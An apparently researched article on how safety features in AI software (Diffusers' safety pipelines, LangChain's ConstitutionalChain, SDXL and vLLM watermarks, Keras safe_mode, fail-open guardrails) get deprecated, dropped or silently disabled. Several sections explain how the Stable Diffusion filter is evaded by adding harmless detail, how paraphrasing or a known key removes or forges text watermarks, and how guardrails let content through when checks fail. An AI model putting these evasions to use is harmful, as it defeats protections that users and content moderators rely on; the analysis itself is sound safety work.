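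Hugging Face advises anyone who runs into problems to reinstall the last version of Diffusers that supported the pipeline. This would probably work, but a user who returns to a 2025 release for the sake of a content filter goes without later security fixes. In version 0.40.0, for example, the maintainers fixed a flaw that let a crafted model file make the library read files outside its own folder. Version 0.42.1, from October 2026, closed a way around the setting that stops a downloaded model from running its own code. The user also loses access to every pipeline added since the older release, unless they keep two installations.

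Other parts of Diffusers show where the process can lead. In version 0.35.0, the maintainers turned off automated tests for Flax, a Google framework that was an alternative to PyTorch, and for ONNX, a format for running models in other software. They deleted Flax support, about 12,000 lines of code, in August 2026 and deprecated ONNX support that October. In both cases, they turned off the tests a year or more before the next step in the notes, and a feature that breaks in the meantime is easier to delete.

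Safe Stable Diffusion may also have been removed. In the notes for version 0.41.0, from 6 October 2026, the maintainers say they have removed "previously deprecated APIs" and advise people with older programs to review the removals. They give two old names for the Lumina pipelines as examples and don't mention Safe Stable Diffusion. Anyone upgrading to the current release would have to test whether the pipeline still loads. If it is gone, a program that tries to import it will at least stop with an error.

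Unusually, each picture also came with the description of unsafe content that the pipeline had applied, or nothing if the safety guidance was off. Setting *k* below 1 turned the guidance off, and a downstream program could detect this by checking the field that held the description. Users who replace the pipeline with a negative prompt would have to build a similar check themselves.

### ConstitutionalChain

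The second feature, LangChain's ConstitutionalChain, checks text. In LangChain, a "chain" is a fixed sequence of steps involving a model. ConstitutionalChain wraps around another chain and checks its answer against a list of principles. Each principle consists of a request for criticism and a request for revision. For example, a developer might ask the model to point out anything in the answer that encourages illegal activity, and then to rewrite the answer without it. The model works through the principles in order, applying each one to the latest version of the answer.

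LangChain's developers deprecated the class in version 0.2.13 and announced that they would remove it in version 1.0. Instead of deleting it, they moved it to langchain-classic, a separate package for older components, where it is still marked as deprecated. To keep using the class, developers have to install that package and change the import line in their code.

For people who want to leave the old class behind, the reference page, LangChain's *ConstitutionalChain*, offers about a hundred lines of sample code. The code uses LangGraph, a newer library from the same developers, and works as follows:

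1. The model answers the user's question.
2. For the first principle, the model fills in a short form with a yes-or-no field for whether the answer needs criticism, and a field for the criticism itself.
3. If it does, the model rewrites the answer. If not, the program goes on to the next principle.
4. The program saves each criticism and revision, and returns the last version of the answer.

With five principles, this takes between six and eleven calls to the model for each question.

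LangChain lists four advantages of the replacement over the old class. The model returns its criticism in a fixed format, so the program no longer has to interpret free text. Developers can also show output as it arrives, save the state of a conversation, and change the code more easily. The fixed format could make the protection more reliable, since a program that misreads a criticism might skip a revision. The other three advantages are about convenience, and the page has no measurements of how often either version catches a harmful answer.

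Users lose a shared component. Thousands of projects that import the same class all get a fix when the maintainers publish one. If each project instead copies a hundred lines of sample code from LangChain's website, it has its own version, and later corrections to the sample don't reach it.

The sample's instructions tell the model to reply "No revisions needed" if the criticism contains nothing worth changing, but the program treats any reply as the new answer. If the model first flags an answer for criticism and then returns that reply, the words "No revisions needed" replace the user's answer. A developer could fix this in two lines, but would first have to notice it.

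A more serious risk comes from showing output as it arrives. The sample prints the program's state after each step, and after the first step that state contains the model's original answer, before any criticism. This helps developers who want to watch the process. In a public chatbot, the same loop would show people the unchecked answer first and the revised one a few seconds later.

The principle in the sample is a placeholder that instructs the model to judge whether the answer is good and then write a better one, so it doesn't guard against any particular harm. The old class has a method for fetching ready-made principles by name, but the sample leaves developers to write their own. The new code also depends on the old code, importing the definition of a principle and two unused prompts from langchain-classic. If LangChain's developers delete the old module, programs built from the sample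 will fail when they start.

These are small problems for a team with experienced programmers, and the new code may well suit them better than the class did. But because of the deprecation, a team that relied on LangChain to maintain the feature now has to test and maintain a small program instead of installing a component. LangChain's notice doesn't direct them to any packaged moderation tool.

### Housekeeping or loss?

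There is strong evidence that the maintainers meant this deprecation as housekeeping. Hugging Face put an identical notice on *K-Diffusion*, a pair of pipelines that offered other ways of removing noise and had nothing to do with safety. BLIP ControlNet, also an ordinary image pipeline, went through the same process. Maintainers who wanted to get rid of a safety feature in particular would be unlikely to deprecate it as part of a general clean-up.

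The workload also makes a clean-up understandable. Version 0.39.0 alone listed 11 additions under new pipelines, and each one brings tests that have to keep passing. Safe Stable Diffusion belongs to an older family of models, and its method doesn't transfer easily to some newer ones. One version of Bria Fibo 2.0, an image model that Diffusers added in October 2026, makes a picture in four steps without classifier-free guidance. The safety formula would have no separate *u* to steer from, and the default warm-up of ten steps would be longer than the whole process. Maintaining the old pipeline would not have helped people using such a model.

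The identical notice also suggests that the maintainers judged a safety feature by the same test as everything else, probably how many people used it and how much work it took. That test is reasonable for K-Diffusion, whose page lists equivalents already in Diffusers. The page for Safe Stable Diffusion lists no alternative, although the paper's own results show that a negative prompt would replace much of it. One more sentence on the page would have told users so. The company had presented the pipeline as an example of its approach to safety only two years earlier, and had promised explanations in its guidelines.

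No public figures seem to exist for how many people used either feature, so it is unclear whether many lost anything. PyPI's repository count covers Diffusers as a whole. Hugging Face could probably measure use of its own pipeline, because its *Installation* guide says that the library reports which pipeline a program requests when it loads a model from the company's website, and that the company uses this information to set priorities. Comparing monthly counts for Safe Stable Diffusion and the ordinary Stable Diffusion pipeline would show whether use had already dwindled before the deprecation.

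Outsiders can only roughly estimate how many people use these features. They could count downloads of the copy of the model that the researchers published for the pipeline, but this would miss some users because Hugging Face's documentation explains that the pipeline also works with ordinary Stable Diffusion weights. They could search public code for the names of the two classes, but this would miss private projects. For ConstitutionalChain, the search would also miss developers who followed LangChain's advice and successfully moved to the sample code. They no longer use the class name, so they would look like they had given up the protection.

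Even a good count of use would not fully show how much people needed Safe Stable Diffusion. Programmers had to find the option and choose it, so low use might partly reflect how hard it was to find. The count would also miss how many people each program serves. The researchers recommended the maximum setting, together with the ordinary safety checker, for sensitive uses such as applications for children. A children's drawing app would appear in Hugging Face's data as one program loading a model now and then, however many children used it. When deciding whether to deprecate the feature, knowing who still uses it would help more than knowing how many do. A maintainer could find out by asking on the pipeline's page some months before ending the tests.

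## How can a safety feature stop working without anyone being told?

A safety feature can become a silent no-op, meaning that it does nothing and users get no notice. This can happen because a package is missing, because one part of a library ignores a setting, or because a check crashes and the program continues as if the content had passed. By contrast, when Hugging Face deprecated Safe Stable Diffusion, it put a notice on the pipeline's page.

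### The Stable Diffusion XL watermark

The Stable Diffusion XL pipeline watermarks each picture with the same hidden sequence of 48 bits, so the watermark can show that a picture is machine-made but not who made it. According to a comment in a copy of the watermark code on Hugging Face, the sequence comes from a demonstration program by Stability AI, which developed the model.

The separate package that hides the bits is called invisible-watermark and comes from another GitHub project. A copy of the pipeline's source code on Hugging Face shows what happens if a user hasn't installed it:

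1. A programmer loads the pipeline and leaves the option add_watermarker blank, as most sample code does.
2. Because the option is blank, the pipeline looks for invisible-watermark on the machine.
3. If the package is there, the pipeline creates a watermarker. If not, it stores an empty value in the watermarker's place.
4. The pipeline generates the picture, finds no watermarker to apply, and returns the picture unmarked.

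The code prints no warning at the third step. The user can't see the difference either, since the watermark is supposed to be invisible.

A programmer who sets add_watermarker to True on the same machine gets an error, because the pipeline tries to create a watermarker from code it never imported. A programmer who relies on the default gets no warning.

People who read the usage guide would know about the package, because Hugging Face includes it in the installation commands and asks for version 0.2.0 or later. The pipeline's reference page is less helpful, because it explains the default in the last entry of a long list of parameters and doesn't mention the watermark in its tips or sample code.

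The maintainers loosened the requirement on purpose. The notes for Diffusers 0.19.2, reproduced by NewReleases, describe a change (#4346) that lets users disable the watermarker "under certain circumstances" to make the model easier to use. Some users wanted it gone. In the discussion thread *Visible red dots all over the image*, one person attributed the dots to "a very aggressive watermark", and another could hardly believe that anyone would spoil the pictures deliberately. If the watermark caused the dots, that was a good reason to let users turn it off. But the pipeline treats a missing package the same way as a user's decision to turn the watermark off.

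### The Keras setting that older files bypassed

Keras is a library for building neural networks. A Keras model can contain a Lambda layer, which holds Python code written by the model's author, so opening a stranger's model could run that person's code. The safe_mode option is supposed to prevent this by refusing to load such layers. It is on by default, like PyTorch's restricted loading mode.

In 2025 a security researcher found that the safe_mode option did nothing for files in Keras's older format, whose names end in .h5 or .hdf5. The researcher's report, in OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), traces the option through the code. A user calls load_model, the function that opens saved models, with safe_mode set to True. If the file is in the newer .keras format, load_model uses a loader that applies the setting. If the file is in the older format, load_model passes the file's name and two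 other options to a different loader, but leaves out safe_mode. That loader has no check of its own, so it opens the Lambda layer and returns a working model. Any harmful code in the layer runs with the same permissions as the user's program.

The fault, CVE-2025-9905, affected all 27 releases from 3.0.0 to 3.11.2, and Keras's developers fixed it in 3.11.3. OSV lists its severity as 8.7 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2025-9905 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, gives Google's lower score of 7.3. Both scores count as high. Keras 3 still opened the older files only for backward compatibility. The researcher argued that the option should at least raise an error when it could not protect the user, and offered to write the missing check.

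Whether this was a bug is debatable. Keras's documentation stated that safe_mode applied only to the newer format, and the researcher conceded that the behavior was in some sense intentional. However, when the researcher asked several colleagues what they would expect the option to do with an older file, none expected Keras to silently ignore the option, even after reading the documentation. The test was small and informal, but the colleagues were all cybersecurity researchers, and ordinary users are unlikely to read the documentation more carefully. The limitation therefore needed an error message as well as a note in the documentation.

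The same option later failed in other parts of Keras. According to NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2*, another type of layer could load an outside TensorFlow model regardless of the safe_mode setting, until the developers fixed this in January 2026. That August, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) described a fault in the check for Lambda layers itself. If nobody had set the option, the check treated it as off when it should have counted as on. This exposed programs that copied a model or rebuilt a layer from its description without using the usual loading function. The developers fixed the fault in versions 3.12.3 and 3.15.0.

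Older files also received other protections late. NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.12.2* reports that the developers strengthened the checks on the contents of .h5 files and extended them to the older loader. Users see safe_mode as one switch, but the developers have to connect it separately to every way the program can load a model, and they can forget to do so each time they add a new kind of layer, file or function.

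### Guardrails that let content through when they fail

The watermark and the Keras setting always fail the same way under the same conditions. A moderation step, which developers often call a guardrail, can also fail on one request and work on the next, because its classifier often runs on another computer that may be overloaded, unreachable or slow. When the check can't run, a guardrail that fails closed stops the request, while one that fails open lets it proceed.

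NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library from NVIDIA, used to fail open in at least two places, meaning that it reported a pass when a check had not worked. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 describe the fixes. The library's classifier is a language model, and the library has to extract the verdict from the text the model writes. When it could not, it used to treat the error as a pass. The library also has a server address that applications can use to check messages without generating a reply. If an application requested a type of check that could not run on the messages it had sent, the server used to return a pass, but it now returns an error.

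In these faults, as in the Keras one, the user asked for a check and got a normal result without it. The Keras fault received a CVE number and a severity score, but NVIDIA listed its fixes with no vulnerability identifier under "Documentation and Behavior Fixes", below the new features, breaking changes and enhancements. Users of older versions would have to read that far to learn that some of their passes might have been meaningless.

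Elsewhere, failing open is the documented default. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from applications to many different language models, can send them to Cygnal, a classifier from the company Gray Swan, on the way. According to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, Cygnal returns a score between 0 and 1, and in the recommended configuration LiteLLM flags scores of 0.5 or more. If Cygnal takes longer than 30 seconds, returns an error, or sends an unusable score or a reply in the wrong format, the check fails and the request proceeds. A request with a score of 0.9 therefore still proceeds if Cygnal has also marked the reply as an error.

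LiteLLM records the failure with the status "guardrail_failed_to_respond", so an operator who watches for that status would know that the check had not run. The person using the chatbot would not know, and neither would an operator who never looked at the logs.

OpenAI's open-source Guardrails library has the same default, but its result is more misleading. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a check can't run, for instance because a developer entered an invalid model name, the library reports that the check's tripwire did not go off. It reports the same thing for a harmless message. OpenAI calls this setting "Fail-Safe Mode", which a reader could easily take to mean that the system blocks content when in doubt. To get an error instead, developers have to turn on "Fail-Secure Mode".

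A library from the security company Mend has the same option with the same default. Mend's *Error handling* lists a missing dependency among the failures that let a request continue, so forgetting to install a package can disable a guardrail, just as it disables the watermark. The result includes a separate field showing that the check failed to run, which a program can read if its developer knows to look for it.

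Some products fail closed (block the request) after one kind of failure and fail open (let it through) after another. When developers connect the monitoring company Fiddler's guardrail to LiteLLM, the integration by default blocks requests when the server is unreachable, but lets them through when Fiddler's detector times out or has an error. Each failure has its own setting, but a developer who sees "fail_closed" in the configuration could reasonably assume that it covers both.

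A safety check can also fail closed by default. In Mozilla.ai's guardrail library, the component that *Nemotron Content Safety* documents rejects a message if it can't read the classifier's verdict. It labels the rejection as a parsing failure, so the developer can tell a broken check from a harmful message. According to NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ*, what NeMo Guardrails does when a check fails depends on the engine, the type of check and the outside service, and developers who write their own checks must decide for themselves.

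### Why ordinary tests pass

Most automated tests check that a program works in normal conditions. A safety feature that silently does nothing passes these tests because the program still returns a picture, a model or a reply.

Suppose 1,000 machines run the Stable Diffusion XL pipeline, 60% of them have the watermark package, and each generates 100 pictures. These figures are invented. A functional test on each machine confirms that the pipeline returns a picture of the right size without an error.

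| | Machines with the package | Machines without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | 600 | 400 |
| Machines that pass the test | 600 | 400 |
| Pictures generated | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Pictures with a watermark | 60,000 | 0 |

Every machine passes, yet 40% of the pictures have no watermark. If the machines without the package were busy servers generating 1,000 pictures each, 400,000 of the 460,000 pictures, or 87%, would have no watermark. The share of machines with the package therefore doesn't reliably indicate the share of pictures with a watermark.

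The missing marks also make the remaining ones less useful. Suppose a website receives the 100,000 pictures in the table along with 100,000 photographs, and has a perfect detector for the watermark. The detector correctly identifies 60,000 pictures as machine-made. The other 140,000 images have no mark, but 40,000 of them, or 29%, are machine-made. If every machine had the package, any unmarked image in this collection would have to be a photograph.

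A test for the watermark might not catch the problem either. Developers usually install every optional package on their test machines so they can test every feature. The watermark would be present there and the test would pass, while users who had installed only the basic library got unmarked pictures.

Thorough testing could miss the Keras fault for a different reason. A test that safe_mode blocks Lambda layers in the newer format would pass, and so would a test that an ordinary older file still opens. Only a test that loaded an older file containing a Lambda layer would fail, and the developers had little reason to write one because their documentation excluded that combination.

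For a guardrail that fails open, the outcome depends on both the message and the state of the check:

| Message | Check runs | Check fails to run |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Allowed | Allowed |
| Harmful | Blocked | Allowed |

Developers normally test with a working classifier, or with a stand-in that always answers, so they see only how the software behaves when the classifier responds. Even if the classifier is broken during a test, a harmless message still gets the expected result. The fault shows only when someone sends a harmful message while the classifier is down, and a test has to create that situation deliberately.

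### When failing open makes sense

The main argument for failing open is that a safety check should not be able to take down a working service. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), an engineering blog post, describes a kind of outage that its author considers increasingly common. The main language model worked normally all night, but the classifier in front of it timed out. The program turned each timeout into a refusal, so every user's request failed for forty minutes. The engineer who wrote that code had never realized it decided what would happen in an outage. In an earlier post, *Build vs Buy for Guardrails* (2026), the same blogger writes that most teams find out whether their system fails open or closed only during an incident. This claim rests on engineering experience rather than a survey, but the defaults described above make it believable.

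False alarms are another drawback of failing closed. Some classifiers reason in text before giving a verdict, and developers limit how much text they may produce. NVIDIA's *Content Safety* page explains that a classifier that reaches the limit while still reasoning returns nothing, and NeMo Guardrails typically treats the empty answer as unsafe. The default limit is 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a harmless question that requires long reasoning could get a refusal. The library logs a warning, and a developer can raise the limit.

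A simple calculation shows when failing open costs less. Let *p* be the share of requests that would cause harm if nothing checked them, *H* the cost of letting one of those through, and *B* the cost of refusing a harmless request. While the check is down, failing open costs *p* × *H* per request on average, and failing closed costs (1 − *p*) × *B*. Failing open is cheaper when:

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *B*

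Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a minute and one in 1,000 is harmful (again, invented figures). In a forty-minute outage, failing open lets 40 harmful requests through, while failing closed refuses 39,960 harmless ones. Failing open is the better choice unless a harmful request does at least 999 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. An insult from a chatbot probably isn't that harmful, but giving a child instructions for self-harm could easily be worse than that.

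The result also depends on *p* staying the same during the outage. If people notice that the check is down and exploit it, *p* rises. At 5%, the same outage lets through 2,000 harmful requests, and failing open is better only if each does less harm than 19 wrongful refusals. Other protections lower *p*. A model that refuses most harmful requests by itself leaves fewer for the guardrail to catch, so a short outage matters less.

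*H* is also higher when the language model can take actions as well as produce text. Cygnal can check a model's tool calls, which are instructions to run a program or use another service. An operator can review an offensive reply after an outage and apologise for it, but may not be able to recover files that a tool call has deleted. The same application could sensibly fail open for conversation and closed for actions that nobody can undo.

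Failing open also doesn't fully preserve the service, because users can still face long delays. LiteLLM waits up to 30 seconds for Cygnal by default, and the recommended configuration checks both the request and the reply. If Cygnal stopped responding, a user could wait an extra minute for an unchecked answer. A shorter timeout would reduce the delay, but more checks would fail when Cygnal was merely slow.

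The availability argument depends on the failure being temporary. An invalid model name or a missing package doesn't fix itself, so it disables the check from the first request until someone notices. That may never happen, because users rarely complain when a chatbot answers them. OpenAI's and Mend's defaults treat these permanent faults the same way as a brief network problem. A program could instead exit at startup if its configuration is wrong, and still fail open during a short outage later. This would barely reduce availability, because the developer would see the error before any users arrived.

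## Why do successors often lack the safety features of the software they replace?

When developers write a successor, they usually start with new code and then decide which old features to bring across. A safety feature that nobody asks for can be left in the old software, still working, while users move to the new one. This happened to Stable Diffusion's content filter and to a text watermark in one of Hugging Face's servers. The developers of the new text server wanted speed, simpler code and widely used features, and the watermark offered none of these. Both features had weaknesses, but these don't fully explain why the features disappeared.

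### How the Stable Diffusion safety checker works

The safety checker compares each finished picture with a fixed list of forbidden concepts. It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into long lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a caption that fits it get similar embeddings. The checker had no documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the steps from its code:

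1. Stable Diffusion generates a picture, and CLIP computes the picture's embedding.
2. The checker compares this embedding with 17 stored ones, each representing a forbidden concept. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
3. Each concept has its own threshold. If the similarity is above the threshold for any of them, the checker replaces the picture with a black one.

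The checker also stores three "special care" concepts, and it becomes stricter when a picture resembles one of them. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, reproduces the code, which computes a score for each concept:

score = similarity − threshold + adjustment

A score above zero for any of the 17 concepts blocks the picture. The adjustment added to the score is normally 0, but it rises to 0.01 if the picture matches a special care concept. For example, using invented figures, a picture with a similarity of 0.195 to a concept whose threshold is 0.200 scores −0.005 and passes. If the same picture also matches a special care concept, it scores 0.005 and the user gets a black square.

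The developers published the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them, telling Rando and colleagues that this was to spare users explicit content. The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 exactly, and came very close on the other two, by running lists of explicit terms through CLIP and looking for matches. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, and the three special care concepts described children. The checker did not block violence or gore because neither was on the list.

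### From default to omission

Stable Diffusion's safety checker was part of the code around the model, not the model itself. Developers added it to the Stable Diffusion repository three days before the public release in August 2022, and Hugging Face's Diffusers library ran it by default. Anyone who ran the model's weights with other code did not get the checker.

Hugging Face soon made the checker easier to leave out. From Diffusers 0.5.1, programmers could set the safety_checker option to None, according to a post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a discussion thread for a programming course. The poster asked readers not to do this in anything facing the public and warned that it might breach the model's licence. The checker had in effect become what Hugging Face's *Pipelines* page calls an optional component, a part that a pipeline can run without.

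The pipeline for Stable Diffusion XL has no safety checker. The user who started the *SDXL Safety Checker* thread had loaded the checker with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and wanted to do the same with the new pipeline. The reply recommends loading the old checker separately and running it on the finished pictures. This works because the checker needs only a picture, which can come from any model. The sample code in the reply is about 30 lines, so technical difficulty probably doesn't explain the omission.

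The sample also has a flaw that could mislead users. It passes a copy of each picture to the checker, which blacks out any copies it flags. But by default, the function returns the original pictures with a list of the ones the checker flagged, so a program that ignores the list will display the flagged pictures. The checker still logs a warning that it will return a black image instead, so a developer who reads the log would think the filter was working.

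The thread covers only Stable Diffusion XL. Hugging Face's list has about 60 entries, including one for Flux, a newer image model from Black Forest Labs, and each pipeline has its own set of components. Programmers can check for a filter by loading a pipeline and printing its "components" property. They have to check again whenever they change pipelines, because the new one may not have a filter even if the old one did.

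Sometimes a company that hosts the model supplies the filter instead. According to its *Safety checking* page, the hosting service Replicate turns on a safety checker when people use Stable Diffusion XL, Flux or modified versions of either on its website. The page describes the checker as part of the models, which probably means the versions that Replicate hosts, since the Diffusers pipeline for Stable Diffusion XL has none. People who run Stable Diffusion XL through Diffusers therefore have to add a filter that they would already have on Replicate's website.

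### The watermark in Text Generation Inference

Text Generation Inference is Hugging Face's server for language models, a program that loads a model and answers requests from applications. Hugging Face's *Text Generation Inference* page lists watermarking as a feature. The method, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), marks text by slightly changing how likely the model is to choose certain words.

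A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities and picks a token. The watermark changes the logits before the model picks:

1. The software computes a number from the previous token and uses it to start a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share *g* of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
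3. The software adds a constant, *δ*, to the logit of every green token.
4. The model picks the next token from the new probabilities.

Adding *δ* multiplies the weight of each green token by e^*δ*, which is about 7.4 when *δ* is 2. If the green tokens together had a 25% chance before, they now have 0.25 × 7.4 / (0.25 × 7.4 + 0.75), or about 71%. The change is much smaller when one word is almost certain. If "Obama" has a 99% chance of following "Barack" but is on the red list, its chance falls only to about 93%, even if every other token is green. The watermark is therefore strong in text where many words would fit, and weak in computer code or memorised passages.

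To detect the watermark, someone needs the text and the rule for making the lists, but not the model. The detector rebuilds the green list for each position and counts how many tokens are on it. If *G* of the *T* tokens are green, the score is:

*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*))

The top line is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that number. In a 200-token text with *g* = 0.25, chance would produce about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector finds 80, *z* is 30/6.1, or about 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which text without a watermark would exceed about three times in 100,000. In their test with *g* = 0.5 and *δ* = 2, the detector caught 98.4% of the 200-token watermarked texts.

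If a server lacks the feature, a 200-token answer has about 50 green tokens and a *z* near zero, like human-written text. A reader sees no difference. Even a partial move can hide the mark. If half of the 200 tokens come from the old server and half from a new one without the feature, the detector finds about 40 + 25 = 65 green tokens, which gives a *z* of 2.4, well below the threshold.

Many users can expect to make such a move because Hugging Face has put Text Generation Inference into maintenance mode and now accepts only minor bug fixes, documentation improvements and light maintenance. It recommends two other open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang, as well as llama.cpp and MLX for people who run models on their own machines. Hugging Face doesn't warn in the maintenance notice that users may lose the watermark.

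### What vLLM and SGLang offer instead

vLLM has no built-in watermark. vLLM's *Logits Processors* page lists three built-in processors, which are pieces of code that adjust the logits before the model picks a token. One discards unlikely tokens, another raises or lowers the chances of tokens that the user names, and the third enforces a minimum length. The server has other controls, such as a penalty for repetition, but none of them marks the text.

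Anyone who wants a watermark has to supply it as a custom processor, and vLLM's developers have redesigned the way to do this twice.

| Design | How a custom processor works | What happens to older processors |
|---|---|---|
| V0 | The user sends a function with an individual request | – |
| V1 | The server loads a class (a reusable block of code) at startup and applies it to many requests together | The developers deprecated functions sent with a request |
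| Model Runner V2 | The server loads a class with a different set of methods | The server rejects classes written for V1 |

Each redesign also left a period without support. In a 2025 guide to V1, vLLM's developers wrote that the new design was on by default wherever it could handle the job, but that they were still working on the replacement for per-request functions. An operator with a custom watermark could go back to V0, which the developers had begun to deprecate. The second gap came in March 2026, when vLLM's *Model Runner V2* introduced another rewrite of the server's core. As of version 0.18.0, the rewritten core did not support logits processors at all. It was opt-in, but the developers planned to make it the default soon.

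The developers have since filled this gap. vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* page describes the new class type and says that the server rejects any other type with a clear error. An operator who upgrades with an old watermark will therefore see this error when the server starts. But the page warns that the interface may change again.

Some operators also had to choose between a watermark and speed. Speculative decoding saves time by having a quick method draft several tokens, which the main model then checks together. V1's code contains an error message, reproduced in vLLM's documentation, stating that custom processors don't work with speculative decoding. The page on the newest design explains how processors should treat drafted tokens, so this restriction appears to be gone.

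SGLang also accepts custom processors, but according to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* page, the operator must enable them with an option when starting the server. To add a watermark this way, the operator has to know about the option and find or write the watermark code.

### A repair from outside

Ceppi and Sanchez (2026), two researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published a watermark for vLLM in *Flip, Don't Shuffle*. They observed that the original method is slow because it shuffles the whole vocabulary at every step, and current models can have vocabularies of more than 150,000 tokens. Their method computes a random number for each token separately and puts the token on the green list if the number is below *g*. The size of the green list therefore varies slightly from step to step, but they proved that the *z*-score still works in the same way.

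How slow the original is depends on the variant. One variant uses the candidate token as well as the preceding tokens to decide whether the candidate is green, which makes the mark harder to remove by editing. Ceppi and Sanchez found that, with 16 requests at once, this variant added 27.7 seconds to a job that normally took about three. A simpler variant uses only the preceding tokens. By a rough calculation from their timings, it would add about a tenth to the generation time with 16 requests and about a third with 256. The new method added less than 1% in the same test, even though it uses the candidate tokens too. In a separate test on vLLM, it reduced requests per second by 11.5% with eight requests at once and by about 1% with 32 or more.

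The researchers had trouble finding another watermark to compare on vLLM. They report that no vLLM processor exists for SynthID, Google's text watermark, so they ran the main speed test in Hugging Face's Transformers library instead. Google's official SynthID code needed an old version of that library, so they had to pick a language model that version could run.

The plug-in itself, *vllm-sbw*, reached version 1.0.0 in August 2026. An operator installs the package and names the processor when starting the server, and a separate package detects the mark. This makes green-list watermarking available to vLLM users again, but it takes more care than a built-in feature would:

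- Once the plug-in is loaded, it uses a *δ* of 2 unless told otherwise. Any application that sends requests can set *δ* to 0 and get unmarked text, so an operator who wants to guarantee the mark has to block that setting.
- The documentation gives a default value for the secret key that determines the green lists. Anyone who knows the key can work out the lists, and could then remove the mark or forge it in text that a person wrote. Operators should choose their own key and give it to whoever runs the detector.
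- Ceppi and Sanchez tested their software with vLLM 0.19.1. If version 1.0.0 of the plug-in uses the older type of class, current versions of vLLM will reject it. One of the plug-in's usage examples also passes the processor along with a request's settings, the method that vLLM's developers deprecated in V1.

vLLM's developers have no obligation to keep the plug-in working, so the plug-in's maintainers have to keep up with vLLM's changes. If the processor were built in, vLLM's developers would be responsible for updating it when they redesigned the interface.

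### How developers decide what to bring across

vLLM's documents show fairly clearly how the developers choose. In the V1 guide, vLLM's developers classified some old features as delayed, meaning that they planned to bring them back, and others as deprecated, meaning that they would not do so without "strong demand". They deprecated one feature, best_of, because few people used it. They also invite outsiders to propose a new built-in processor if it is likely to be useful to "a wide audience", according to vLLM's page on processors.

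vLLM's developers wanted Model Runner V2 to be faster and its code easier to understand. In the announcement, they reported 56% more output per second in a test with a very small model, and 6.3% less time per token in a test of speculative decoding. The main file of the old version had grown to more than 6,700 lines. They decided to reconsider each old feature from first principles instead of copying it, and accepted that this would take longer.

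These are good reasons for a rewrite, and the developers did not single out safety. The new core also lacked support for LoRA, a popular way to adapt a model with a small add-on file. An operator who depends on LoRA can't run the adapted model without that support and will ask for it back. But the people who benefit most from a text watermark are teachers, website moderators and others who want to know where a text came from. They don't run the server, so they have little reason to follow its development or ask for features.

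The watermark slows generation for the operator and sometimes lowers the quality of the output. *Position* (2025), a paper on watermarks for language models, argues that they will be used in practice only if the incentives of the people involved are aligned. A rule of restoring features when demand for them is strong tends to leave out those that burden operators and benefit other people.

There is no similar explanation for the missing checker in the Stable Diffusion XL pipeline. The maintainers may have decided against including one, or they may not have considered it.

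### Were the old features too weak to keep?

Another possible explanation is that these features worked too poorly to be worth keeping. The safety checker did not detect violence, and people could easily get around it by adding harmless details to a prompt. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photo of a street billboard showing a naked man in an explicit pose, about half of the pictures passed the checker, because the extra details moved each picture's embedding away from the forbidden concepts.

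The checker also blocked harmless pictures. It rejected 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers changed the name to Joe Biden or Penelope Cruz. Boykis tried to generate dolphins and got a black square.

Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues found in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* that newer image models, such as Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion XL and Flux, can write insults, racial slurs and sexually explicit words inside pictures. The old checker's list of 17 sexual concepts does little to catch a racial slur on a painted sign, so users would have gained only modest protection if the maintainers had moved the checker to the new pipelines unchanged.

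The checker's modest protection still has some value. Rando and colleagues found that it blocked many straightforward prompts for nudity, so it could keep users from producing such pictures by accident. Some of its faults also look repairable. The forbidden concepts are stored embeddings with thresholds, so developers could add violence to them by computing new embeddings and choosing thresholds, although they would have to test for false alarms. The researchers asked for better documentation and a public, regularly updated list of known failures.

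The checker's weakness doesn't seem to be why the maintainers left it out, since they would probably then have offered something better or at least explained the problem. Instead, the forum reply recommends the same old checker for Stable Diffusion XL without mentioning its faults. Replicate, which has paying customers, acknowledges that its own checker can be too restrictive but keeps it on for website users, evidently because it thinks an imperfect filter is better than none.

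The text watermark has a different weakness. Ceppi and Sanchez altered 500 marked texts in various ways and measured the average *z* afterwards. With *g* = 0.5 and *δ* = 2, the average *z* before any changes was about 6 for both methods.

| Change to the text | Original method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 10% of the words | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Replace 5% of the characters | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Shuffle the words in each sentence | 0.7 | 1.0 |
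| Paraphrase with another language model | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1.4 to 1.6 |

With a threshold of 4, the watermark usually survives light editing but not paraphrasing, so a student or spammer can usually escape detection by running the text through a second model. The watermark may also make the writing slightly worse. With *g* = 0.25 and *δ* = 2, it raised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to another language model, from about 5.4 to between 6.4 and 6.8. Ceppi and Sanchez consider this increase negligible, but an operator who gets no benefit from the watermark may disagree.

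The watermark's weakness could therefore explain why few operators wanted it. It doesn't explain what the developers chose to build into vLLM, because their published criteria concern demand and usefulness to many people and don't require a feature to resist deliberate evasion. The original method's slowness is at least as plausible an obstacle, since developers who advertise their server's speed would not want a feature that adds a third to generation time.

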